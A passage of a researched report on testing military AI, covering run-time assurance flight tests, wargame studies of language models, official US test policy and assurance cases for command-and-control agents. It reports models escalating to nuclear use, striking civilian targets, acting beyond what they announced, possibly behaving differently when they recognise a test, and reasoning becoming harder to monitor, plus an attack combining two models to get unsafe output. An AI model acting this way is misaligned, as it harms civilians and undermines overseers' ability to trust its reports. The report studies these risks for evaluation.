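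However, the guarantee applies to the equations, and the real aircraft can differ from them. Singletary and colleagues used a model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. If the aircraft in the example took half a second longer to respond than predicted, it would drop about 100 feet below the limit. During the flights, the component limited commands to 4 g, but the measured force exceeded this by fractions of a g because the controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The team suggests using a larger safety margin or a better model.

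The altitude limits held, although the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The component passed 14 tests in five flights. This is good evidence that the method works on a real fighter, but 14 tests are too few to establish a low failure rate. However, the component began to intervene well above the minimum altitude, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards that limit. A stronger takeover would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

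Run-time assurance can also hide an agent's faults from anyone who looks only at outcomes. If an agent dived towards the ground on every flight and the run-time assurance component always stopped it, every flight would be recorded as safe. Testers should therefore log how much of the flying the backup does and count its interventions as evidence about the agent.

### The choice of target

The altitude calculation uses no information about the other aircraft. If an agent in level flight at 20,000 feet attacked a friendly fighter, the margin would be 1,300 feet and the component would hardly intervene.

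An engineer could add a rule against attacking friendly aircraft. The backup would be simple, since the weapon could hold its fire, but the component would also have to recognise when to use it. No instrument measures how close a target is to being friendly in the way that an altimeter measures how close an aircraft is to its minimum altitude. If the component uses the same recognition software as the agent, it will repeat that software's errors. A separate identification system would help, but the Patriot crews of 2003 had one, and it failed when the Tornado did not reply.

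The component can enforce limits on where the aircraft flies. Singletary and colleagues also tested a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft may not cross, and the component turned the aircraft away even while the pilot tried to steer across it. A geofence could keep an autonomous weapon out of a town however the agent had classified the vehicles there, but it would not protect a school bus inside the permitted area.

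### Explaining a manoeuvre

Most of these tests measured what the agents did and give only limited evidence about why. Pope and colleagues, however, examined part of their agent's decision by plotting which of its three policies was in control at each moment of a fight, against the angle between the agent's nose and its opponent. They also found that the agent divided its time among the policies differently against an opponent that moved at random than against a copy of itself.

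These records are a simple form of instrumentation. A tester can see that the agent switched to a shooter policy, and the reward formula indicates what that policy had learned to do. But the plots do not establish which inputs caused the switch, or how a network with 12,288 artificial neurons turned those inputs into a rudder movement. Pope and colleagues wrote that a more extensive analysis of the three policies would be interesting, but they focused on the whole agent's performance.

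One of the Have Remy flights shows why such an analysis would be useful. James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled that an agent turned left by banking right and pushing, instead of banking left and pulling, so that the crew floated out of their seats. The manoeuvre may have been a good way to evade the missile. Or the training may not have penalised negative g, in which case the agent had no reason to prefer the turn a pilot would have chosen.

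To distinguish these explanations, testers could replay the recorded inputs in a simulator, force the agent to make the ordinary turn and compare how often the missile hit. They could also retrain the agent with a penalty for negative g. Some learning methods, including the one Lockheed used in 2020, train a second network to estimate the future reward of each action, so testers could check its estimate for each turn. Those estimates would show what training had favoured, but they could be wrong about a real missile.

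Without such experiments, testers have to rely on pilots' judgement, and a pilot may reject a good manoeuvre because it is unfamiliar. Wallin advises involving operators early in development, which would at least reveal these disagreements before the first flight.

### Ordinary F-16s and real sensors

The Air Force is no longer limited to its single X-62A. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16, one of a group of standard fighters fitted with an autonomy kit under a programme called VENOM. The kit automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test agents that fight beyond visual range and in groups. It expects the work to help with collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters.

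According to Search, VENOM is also supposed to build the agent's inputs from the aircraft's own sensors, which would bring perception into the tests. He lists some errors to expect. Radar warning receivers can report threats that do not exist, and infrared cameras can lose track of an aircraft that contrasts poorly with the sky. Without satellite navigation, an aircraft's estimate of its own position can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. After half an hour, a geofence that relied on this estimate could be wrong by about 2,400 feet, even if the run-time assurance worked as designed.

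DARPA's announcement described the flights as a milestone for the test equipment and gave no results for the agents. James Valpiani, then the programme manager, said "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it in war.

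## Language models in simulated crises

Researchers test language models in simulated crises as advisers or as stand-ins for national leaders, not as fielded weapons. The air-combat agents turned numbers into control movements, whereas a large language model receives text and produces text, such as a recommendation to blockade a port. A model that advises a commander is therefore a decision-support system. Cummings explains in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* that such a model could operate a weapon only as part of a larger system that acts on its output. She wants to ban any such use until developers can reliably predict when a model will generate made-up information. Someone has already connected ChatGPT to a voice-controlled gun, and OpenAI cut off that person's access.

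Advice in a crisis is hard to test because experts rarely agree on the right answer, which leaves no test oracle. Unlike a radar or dogfighting agent, however, a language model can write out reasons for its choice in plain English, though it is unclear whether those reasons produced the choice.

### The experiments of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of eight imaginary nations, each run by a copy of the same model. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, and another model then summarised the consequences. The full list had 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base,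 a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback.

Escalation was scored by the severity of the actions. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even from the peaceful start. The nations tended to build up their arms and, in rare cases, launched nuclear weapons. The team's policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), reports that the model without human-feedback training made the most escalatory and unpredictable decisions. This is suggestive evidence that the training helps, but the comparison included only one model without it.

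*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people, which the first experiment had not done. The researchers divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same briefing and had the models simulate whole teams of advisers, running 80 games for each version of the experiment. They then compared how often people and models chose each of 21 actions.

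GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. This does not establish agreement, because 48 teams are too few to reveal moderate differences. Among the significant differences, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let a new AI weapon target automatically, but all three models also more strongly preferred to hold fire unless fired upon. The simulated advisers rarely argued with each other. Describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their recommendations.

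The third experiment, reported in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024), tested whether a model gives the same advice twice. Five models answered in their own words, and Shrivastava and colleagues scored how much each model's answers to the same crisis differed in meaning. All five models' answers differed far more than changes in wording would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Answers varied less when the models had to respond to a specific new incident, probably because the incident left fewer reasonable options.

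### Nuclear crises between models

The models of 2024 are now several generations old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer ones, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. The seven scenarios included a threatened alliance, a race for resources and fear of a first strike.

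On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose a real one, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

Payne measured how far each model escalated. The following counts are worked out from his percentages, with both sides of a model's game against itself included:

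| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Nuclear threats and attacks seldom deterred the opponent, which de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

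The two all-out wars in GPT-5.2's row were accidents. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, to imitate technical failures and unauthorised launches. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and this rule turned both into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war, though some of the paper's footnotes describe GPT-5.2's two wars as its choice. A decision system's log should therefore record the action the system selected separately from the action that took place.

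GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons on one of the six sides it played in open-ended games and on all eight it played in games with a deadline. Testers who saw only the open-ended games would have called it passive. It won six of its 12 games against rivals, but none of the four that were open-ended. If the wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, the chance of this would have been only 3 per cent. But only certain scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

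At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but above the nuclear threshold it often went further than it had announced. A test that covered only minor disputes would therefore have overstated how far an opponent or ally could trust its announcements.

### Strikes on civilian targets

Payne's models chose levels of violence rather than particular targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' simulation to examine targeting. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each completed 30 runs of an air war between six fictional nations, with ten runs in each of three regions. Each run lasted 14 turns, and every nation took three actions per turn from a list of 30. Five of the listed actions were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Another five were strikes on dual-use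 targets, such as a bridge or a power station, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

The law of war forbids attacks on purely civilian objects, and all three models made such attacks. They also chose roughly 15 to 17 strikes per run on dual-use objects. Such strikes may be lawful, depending on the circumstances. Drinkall estimated the civilian deaths from each type of civilian or dual-use strike using three historical attacks of that type. The average estimate rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These figures are useful only for comparison, since three attacks on hospitals, for example, cannot show how many people a strike on another hospital would kill.

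Gemini 2.5 had the lowest average, 0.90 civilian strikes per run. This sounds as if a typical run contained about one such strike, but in 25 of its 30 runs there were none. All 27 strikes occurred in the other five runs:

| Model | Average civilian strikes per run | Total in 30 runs | Runs with at least one | Average in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 104 | 20 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | 45 | about 10 | about 4.5 |
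| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 27 | 5 | 5.4 |

Gemini's strikes came in clusters. Its runs had no strikes 83 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 41 per cent expected if strikes had occurred independently and at random (e^−0.9 = 0.41). Runs with at least one civilian strike had about five on average, whichever model was playing, and the models differed mainly in how often such runs occurred. Retaliation may explain the clusters, because the same model controlled all six nations and could respond to its own first strike.

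An official who watched one demonstration of Gemini 2.5 would have had an 83 per cent chance of seeing no civilian strike. An official who watched five would still have had a 40 per cent chance of seeing none, and would have needed to watch 17 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Testers should therefore report the share of runs with any forbidden action and the result of the worst run, as well as the average result.

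### Asking the same question again

A language model computes a score *z* for every possible next word, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a word at random. The probability of word *i* is

*pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)*

where *T*, the temperature, controls how random the draw is. Suppose the scores are 4 for "blockade", 2 for "wait" and 0 for "strike". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 87, 12 and 1.6 per cent. At 0.5, they are 98, 1.8 and 0.03 per cent. Cummings writes that neural networks give different outputs every time they run, but most of the variation comes from this random draw, which the user can reduce.

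Lowering the temperature makes the advice more consistent without making it better. If "blockade" is a mistake, the model will make it nearly every time. Testers would also be less likely to discover that the model could recommend "strike", even though a small change in the briefing might give that option the highest score.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest measurement of this variation so far. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, which the team expanded into 9,514 prompts by changing which country had to decide and adding sentences to the briefing. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In about half of the scenarios, the models had to choose how far to escalate from five options: do nothing, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force,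 or use nuclear force.

The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The options appeared in a new random order each time, which may explain part of this disagreement.

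The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often. It gave five matching answers for 72 per cent of escalation prompts and chose nuclear use in 1.9 per cent of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, and 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from prompts for which it also gave non-nuclear answers. An officer who asked one of those prompts only once could have received either kind of advice.

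A simple remedy would be to ask the model the same question five times and take the majority answer. This makes occasional errors less frequent but regular errors more frequent. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of runs, a majority of five independent answers will recommend it only 6 per cent of the time. If it does so in 80 per cent of runs, the majority will recommend it 94 per cent of the time.

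### Changes that should and should not matter

Testers can often say how a model's answers to two versions of a prompt should be related, even when there is no agreed right answer. For example, the model's choices should not depend on the order in which options are listed, but they should depend on whether its advisers are cautious or reckless. Testers can therefore change one detail of a prompt, run both versions many times and compare the results. They do not need access to the model's internals.

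| Change | Should it matter? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing two options on arms control | No | Llama 4 chose whichever came second 65% of the time (Jensen and colleagues) |
| Moving the air war from the South China Sea to the Middle East | No | Gemini 2.5 made 82% more dual-use strikes; civilian strikes did not differ significantly by region (Drinkall) |
| North Korea decides instead of the United States | Perhaps | The average share of nuclear options was 31% instead of 10% (Jensen and colleagues) |
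| Adding that the state's survival is at stake and a strategic nuclear strike is possible | Perhaps | DeepSeek's share of nuclear options rose by 8 points, and GPT-5.2's and GLM's by 4 (Jensen and colleagues) |
| Mentioning a tactical strike instead of a strategic one | Probably | Only DeepSeek and ERNIE answered significantly differently (Jensen and colleagues) |
| Describing the advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths | Yes | No significant difference (Lamparth and colleagues) |

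Llama 4 chose the second option 65 per cent of the time. Because the order was random, this means that moving an option from first place to second raised its chance of selection by about 31 percentage points on average. Jensen and colleagues do not regard the order effects as a major concern, and random ordering does balance them out in their overall rates. But an officer who sees one answer to one list could receive a recommendation that depends on the order of the options. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

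It can be hard to decide whether a change to a scenario should change a model's advice. States have different nuclear doctrines, and some threaten early nuclear use, so a good adviser might give North Korea different advice from other states. Jensen and colleagues read a sample of answers closely and found that a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. They therefore decline to call the differences in advice between countries a bias.

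Lamparth and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they added the president's priorities to the briefing, which were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often. It may have ignored the instruction to avoid escalation, or put service members' lives first, as ordered. Testers could find out which by adding the three priorities one at a time.

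### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of assessments, predictions and justifications. This gives researchers far more to read than the plots of an air-combat agent's policies, but the text is useful for diagnosis only if it accurately reflects the models' reasoning. A model might choose an action for reasons it does not mention and write a plausible justification.

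Payne tried to make the model's reasoning affect its decisions by splitting each turn into separate requests. The model wrote an assessment, then a prediction, and the request for a decision included both word for word. The assessment could therefore influence the decision, but not the other way round. This order does not prove that the model used what it had written, because the decision request also contained other information about the game. The model also had to explain how its action fitted its prediction, but it did so in response to the same request as the decision, so the explanation could easily have been a justification after the fact.

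Payne cites as evidence that the reasons mattered that Claude wrote of a limit on how far it would escalate and never exceeded it. But in another game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that it was losing territory because of its restraint, but it remained restrained. Its reasoning and actions matched much more closely under deadlines. Payne concludes that the connection between reasoning and action varied with the situation and leaves the cause to future research.

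These observations are only correlations. An experiment would be more convincing, and Payne's separate requests make one fairly easy. Suppose a model writes that the enemy will probably back down, and then chooses a nuclear threat. Testers could change "will probably back down" to "will probably retaliate", leave the rest unchanged and request the decision again 50 times. If the model still made the threat as often as before, that sentence had little effect on its choice. If the threats became rarer, the sentence mattered, although the text could still omit other causes.

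Testers can also check for such missing causes by adding a remark that a senior officer prefers the blockade, confirming that this makes the model recommend a blockade more often, and counting how many of the affected answers mention the officer. Llama 4's sensitivity to the order of options allows a similar test without an added remark. If its explanations discussed only trust and inspections, they would omit the order of the options, which had strongly affected its answers.

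Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Even faithful reasoning can be hard to monitor, because a text could reflect the decision accurately and still be too compressed or unusual for a person to follow. Whether the problem is faithfulness or monitoring, a safety argument that relies on reading a model's reasons must be checked again for every new version.

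### Measurements inside the network

Testers who do not trust the model's written reasons can look at its activations, the numbers it computes while turning the prompt into an answer. A probe tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information, such as whether the target is civilian.

To build a probe, testers collect many prompts about civilian and military targets and record a list of activations, *h*, for each one. They then train a simple formula to tell the two groups apart:

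*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))*, with *s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b*

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the target is civilian, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. In an invented case with two activations, *h* = (2, 1), *w* = (1.5, −1) and *b* = −1, which gives *s* = 1 and *p* = 73 per cent. If the model's written reasons identified the same target as a weapons depot, testers would have a conflict to investigate.

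The probe may have learned the wrong feature, just as the radar networks learned the grass. If every training prompt about civilians mentioned a hospital, the probe might only detect the word "hospital". Testers therefore need to try it on prompts about schools, markets and homes. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, testers can change the activations while the model runs. Moving *h* against the direction of *w* until *s* falls from 1 to −1 lowers the probe's estimate to 27 per cent. If the model then recommends the strike more often, and equally large changes in random directions have no such effect, the information probably influenced the decision.

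These methods require access to the network's internals. Outsiders have that access when developers publish a model's weights, as with Llama and DeepSeek, but not for GPT-5.2, Claude or Gemini. An armed force that buys a closed model would need the developer's cooperation, and would have to repeat the measurements after any further training for military use.

None of the six wargame studies from 2024 to 2026 measured activations or tested a decision system that an armed force has fielded, so none is an interpretability study of a military decision system. Drinkall collected the models' written reasoning but analysed only their actions. Jensen and colleagues cannot explain why their models differ. The Shapley values calculated for radar images concern military perception, but the networks that process those images only label vehicles and do not choose what to do about them.

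### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results do not show how it behaves in use.

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of all test prompts. If it makes an unlawful recommendation in a fraction *f₁* of the tests it recognises and *f₂* of the others, the testers will observe a failure rate of

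*f = a·f₁ + (1 − a)·f₂*

If the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests as tests and never fails those, but fails 5 per cent of the others, its failure rate across all the tests is 0.5 per cent. It would then have a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. The usual conclusion from such a result, that the model fails at most once in 100 trials, would be correct for the tests. But in a real crisis that the model took to be real, its failure rate would be 5 per cent, five times that limit. More trials of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.5 per cent rate.

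Rivera and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by not telling the models that they were in a simulation and by describing the actions in the prompts as having real-world consequences. But they named the nations after colours, which a model could easily connect with a game. Lamparth and colleagues told their models to simulate a wargame. Jensen and colleagues used real countries, but their multiple-choice questions look more like an exam than a request from a military headquarters.

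Testers could ask a model after each run whether it thought the situation was real, but the question may suggest the answer. They could also make the same crisis look more or less like a test, for example by using realistic documents instead of invented names, and see whether the advice changes. With access to the model's activations, they could train a probe to detect when the model recognises a test, then suppress the activity it detects. If the recommendations became more violent, the ordinary test results were probably too favourable.

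A model could also make the opposite error of treating a real crisis as an exercise. Armed forces hold many exercises, and the messages sent in them are meant to look real. A model that had learned to associate such messages with exercises might give reckless advice in a real crisis, as if no one would act on it.

### Playing for drama

A model that recognises a simulated crisis as a game could also look more dangerous than it is. Language models learn from novels, films and histories in which crises usually get worse before they end, and a prompt about rival leaders with nuclear weapons may lead them to continue that kind of story. The results would then reflect how people write about war more than the advice a headquarters would receive.

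Payne's briefing gives this objection some support. It described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, with an "intuitive with bravado" decision-making style. Playing that leader, Gemini wrote that it used bravado and unpredictability deliberately. Payne presents this unpredictability as part of Gemini's strategic personality, but Gemini was also repeating the briefing. According to a footnote, one of the remarks he uses to illustrate the trait came from Claude playing the same leader. The rules also encouraged escalation by awarding territory for the more extreme action. The models' refusal to make concessions may therefore be partly a reasonable response to the game.

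Payne replies that models need some historical context to draw on what they know, and that every model played both leaders and kept its distinctive behaviour in both roles. The same briefing also produced very different games. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, so the format does not force every model to escalate. But the models that did escalate might not have done so with a plainer briefing, since the same briefing could prompt escalation in some models and not in others.

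Rivera and colleagues accept that the details of their prompts probably affected the results, but expect that real users would also give a model goals and historical background. Drinkall concedes that a list in which half of the actions are strikes may have encouraged aggression. But the list cannot be the whole explanation. Nations that picked at random from the 30 options would have made about 42 civilian strikes in a run of about 252 actions, while the models averaged between 0.9 and 3.5. The models usually avoided such strikes, but the law does not allow even occasional attacks on a hospital full of patients.

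Jensen and colleagues reran some of their prompts with "none of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 about arms control, where they proposed cooperation under certain conditions. The fixed list had therefore hidden some moderate advice. But across all four subjects, two reviewers found that most of the models' proposals were close to an option already on the list. Of the 12 proposals that neither reviewer could match to the model's usual answer, eight were more restrained than that answer and four were more forceful.

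Lamparth and colleagues' experiment addresses the objection more directly, because the human experts received the same dramatic briefing as the models. If the drama alone had caused the aggressive choices, the experts should have made them as often as the models did. However, the experiment compared the experts with only three old GPT models in one scenario, and Payne and Drinkall had no human players. Repeating their games with officers playing some of the roles would show how much of the violence comes from the models and how much from the game.

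## Official testing in 2025 and 2026

Wargame studies can reveal risks of using language models in armed forces, but officials decide how much evidence a system needs before troops receive it. For American weapons, the main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which also defines the term "autonomous weapon system".

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's 2023 text applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software, and testers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, first during development and then in operational tests with ordinary military users. Together with training and doctrine, this work should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon functions as expected against an enemy who adapts, that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that failures are rare and limited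 in their effects. If the weapon cannot stay within that time and area, it must stop the attack or get further input from the operator.

The directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. One programme could stop after 299 clean trials and another after 2,995, and both could claim to have met the standard. A single threshold would be unlikely to suit both a munition used over the open sea and one used over a town. But without any threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether an approved weapon passed a strict test or a lenient one.

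If developers change a weapon after its first operational test, testers must run regression tests to check that the change has not broken anything that used to work. They must also identify any new operating states and any new ways of moving between states. This second check suits a program with a short list of states, such as "searching", "tracking" and "attacking". A retrained neural network could keep the same three states but start labelling cranes as launchers, and comparing the old and new lists would not reveal the error.

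Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this approval. A Patriot battery guarding an air base would probably be exempt, but the testing duties would still apply. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. All these duties may change, because the White House ordered an updated directive in June 2026, with a deadline that passed by the end of September.

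Other governments have more general rules. The British Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) describes the ministry's work on governance, risk management, training and accountability for AI. The ministry's testing rules are in a separate directive, JSP 936, published in November 2024, which covers verification and validation among the stages of a system's life. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, whose current mandate ends in 2026, uses eleven guiding principles that date from 2019. Under one of them, states should make risk assessment part of designing, developing, testing and deploying new weapons technology, but it sets no failure rate or number of trials.

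### The 2025 guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025, gives more practical advice, mainly for government test teams that work independently of the manufacturer. It covers machines that act physically in the world, whether they run on learned networks or complex hand-written rules.

The guidebook lists several reasons why such machines are hard to test. Their requirements are often vague, contradictory or impossible to test. Nobody knows how a black-box component will perform in situations that testers have not tried. Responsibility for safety also shifts from the user to the designers, developers and testers, because no operator is continuously in control. Testers of a fully autonomous weapon cannot assume, as the Patriot's testers did, that operators will compensate for the software's errors.

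Researchers have already tried many of the recommended methods on satellites, underwater vehicles and the X-62A. These include formal verification, automated searches for performance boundaries, run-time assurance and cognitive instrumentation. The guidebook also recommends adversarial testing, continued testing after the armed forces accept a system, and separate certification for each task. A munition might then be approved to attack radars at sea long before it is approved to attack vehicles in a town.

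To combine this evidence, testers divide the mission and the system into parts, test the parts repeatedly as the design develops, and build an assurance case from the results. Much of the testing takes place in simulation, and some exercises mix real equipment, people in simulators and wholly simulated forces.

Test teams do not have to follow this advice, because the guidebook is not a directive. The binding policies may also lag behind it. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared Pentagon-wide test policies with leading practices in product development. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the policies were not fully consistent with four of these practices: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, collecting user feedback throughout, and using digital twins,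 which are computer models of a product that engineers keep updated with data from the real one. GAO made 13 recommendations.

### From a claim to an argument

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe three elements of an assurance case in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. A claim states what must be true for the system to be acceptable, and evidence is what testers have observed. An argument explains why observations made under test conditions support a claim about the system in the field. They warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument only look like assurance.

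Suppose the developers of the hypothetical loitering munition want to show that it meets the directive's requirement to stay within a geographic area. Their claim is that at most 1 flight in 1,000 ends with an impact outside the permitted area. A guard component, separate from the main software, blocks any attack whose expected point of impact is less than 150 metres inside the boundary. An impact outside the area therefore requires at least one of two failures, and the developers make a smaller claim about each:

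- The munition misjudges its point of impact by more than 150 metres in at most 1 flight in 2,000.
- The guard lets through an attack that it should have blocked in at most 1 flight in 2,000.

If both smaller claims are true, so is the main one, because the probability that at least one of the failures occurs cannot be greater than the sum of their probabilities. This holds whether or not the failures are independent.

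Under the zero-failure formula, each smaller claim needs 5,990 trials without a failure for 95 per cent confidence. But each of the two limits would then have a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the testers could be only 90 per cent confident in both together. To reach 95 per cent overall, they need 97.5 per cent for each, which takes 7,376 trials without a failure per claim. They can test the guard in a simulator, or use a model checker to prove that its code never permits an attack inside the margin. They have to test the navigation unit in flight, and at one flight a day, 7,376 flights would take 20 years. They might instead carry ten units at a time on a cargo aircraft for 738 flights, but they would then have to show that the ten units' errors were unrelated, although all ten flew through the same weather.

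Even if every trial was clean, the argument still has to show that the results would hold in a war, and a reviewer should check this step most closely. The cargo aircraft flew with satellite navigation, which an enemy will probably jam. The test pilot Gregory Search says that an aircraft without it drifts about 25 metres a minute, so six minutes of jamming could use up the whole 150-metre margin. The claim is clear, but the trials don't support it for a flight under jamming.

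The developers could limit the claim to flights with satellite navigation, which would be of little use to a commander. Or they could make the guard widen its margin by 25 metres for every minute since the last satellite fix. In a permitted area four kilometres square, this would have the following effect:

| Minutes without satellite navigation | Margin | Share of the area where the munition may attack |
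|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 m | 86% |
| 20 | 650 m | 46% |
| 40 | 1,150 m | 18% |
| 60 | 1,650 m | 3% |

The repair removes most of the weapon's usefulness late in the mission. It also requires new evidence from flights under jamming that the drift rarely exceeds 25 metres a minute. The finished case would still not show that a rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable. Whoever authorises the weapon has to weigh that risk against military need, cost and time.

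### Agents that advise commanders

The argument for the munition failed at one identifiable point, which the developers could repair. Richard and colleagues looked at AI agents for command and control (directing forces in a mission), for which the argument is weak in many places at once. Each agent is a model connected to a memory, software tools and a control program that lets it work through many steps.

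The Pentagon announced Agent Network in June 2026. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The 2025 guidebook does not cover these agents, because it excludes decision aids that do not physically act.

The researchers went through 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then worked out what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. This gave them eight assumptions in four groups:

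| Group | What testers normally assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide the system's behaviour into kinds and test examples of each; they know what inputs it will receive; its connections to other systems are settled before use |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one unchanging process; test results stay valid until someone changes the system; its objective stays fixed |
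| Composability | A part behaves in the whole much as it did alone |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system well enough, and has the authority and time, to stop it |

In their judgement, the properties that make agents useful weaken all eight.

Testers who divide a system's behaviour into classes and try one example from each can miss important differences within a class. In one of the researchers' scenarios, an agent that reassigns military units proposes to move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes to move the unit that screens the main attacking force, an hour before the attack. Both proposals reassign one unit, so testers might put them in the same class and try only one. If they tried the maintenance unit, they would learn nothing about the proposal that leaves the main force exposed. They could add a separate class for screening units, but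 the agent can combine units, times and tasks in ways that nobody listed.

Test results can also go out of date even when the software hasn't changed. In another of the scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the sea for a group of warships and passes it from one watch officer to the next. The agent stores its own inferences alongside sensor reports without marking which is which. Suppose it infers on Monday that a radar contact is a fishing boat. On Thursday, a new officer sees a fishing boat in the picture, and the agent relies on that inference when it decides which sensors to query. Its behaviour now depends on a memory that did not exist when it was tested. No rule requires a new test, because the software version is the same. Wiping the memory at every change of watch would restore the tested state, but would also remove the continuity that the navy wanted.

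Testing each part separately can miss faults that appear only when the parts are combined. A planning agent might assign a supply plan to one subagent, strike options to another and a reconnaissance plan to a third. Each could be sound on its own, but the supply plan might have a brigade still at the river while the strike plan has it already across. Every subagent could pass 299 trials without an error and the combined plan could still be impossible to carry out. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe output in 43 per cent of attempts by combining two models, but in less than 3 per cent when attacking either model alone. The experiment tested deliberate misuse, not a military staff system, but it shows how differently a combination can behave from its parts.

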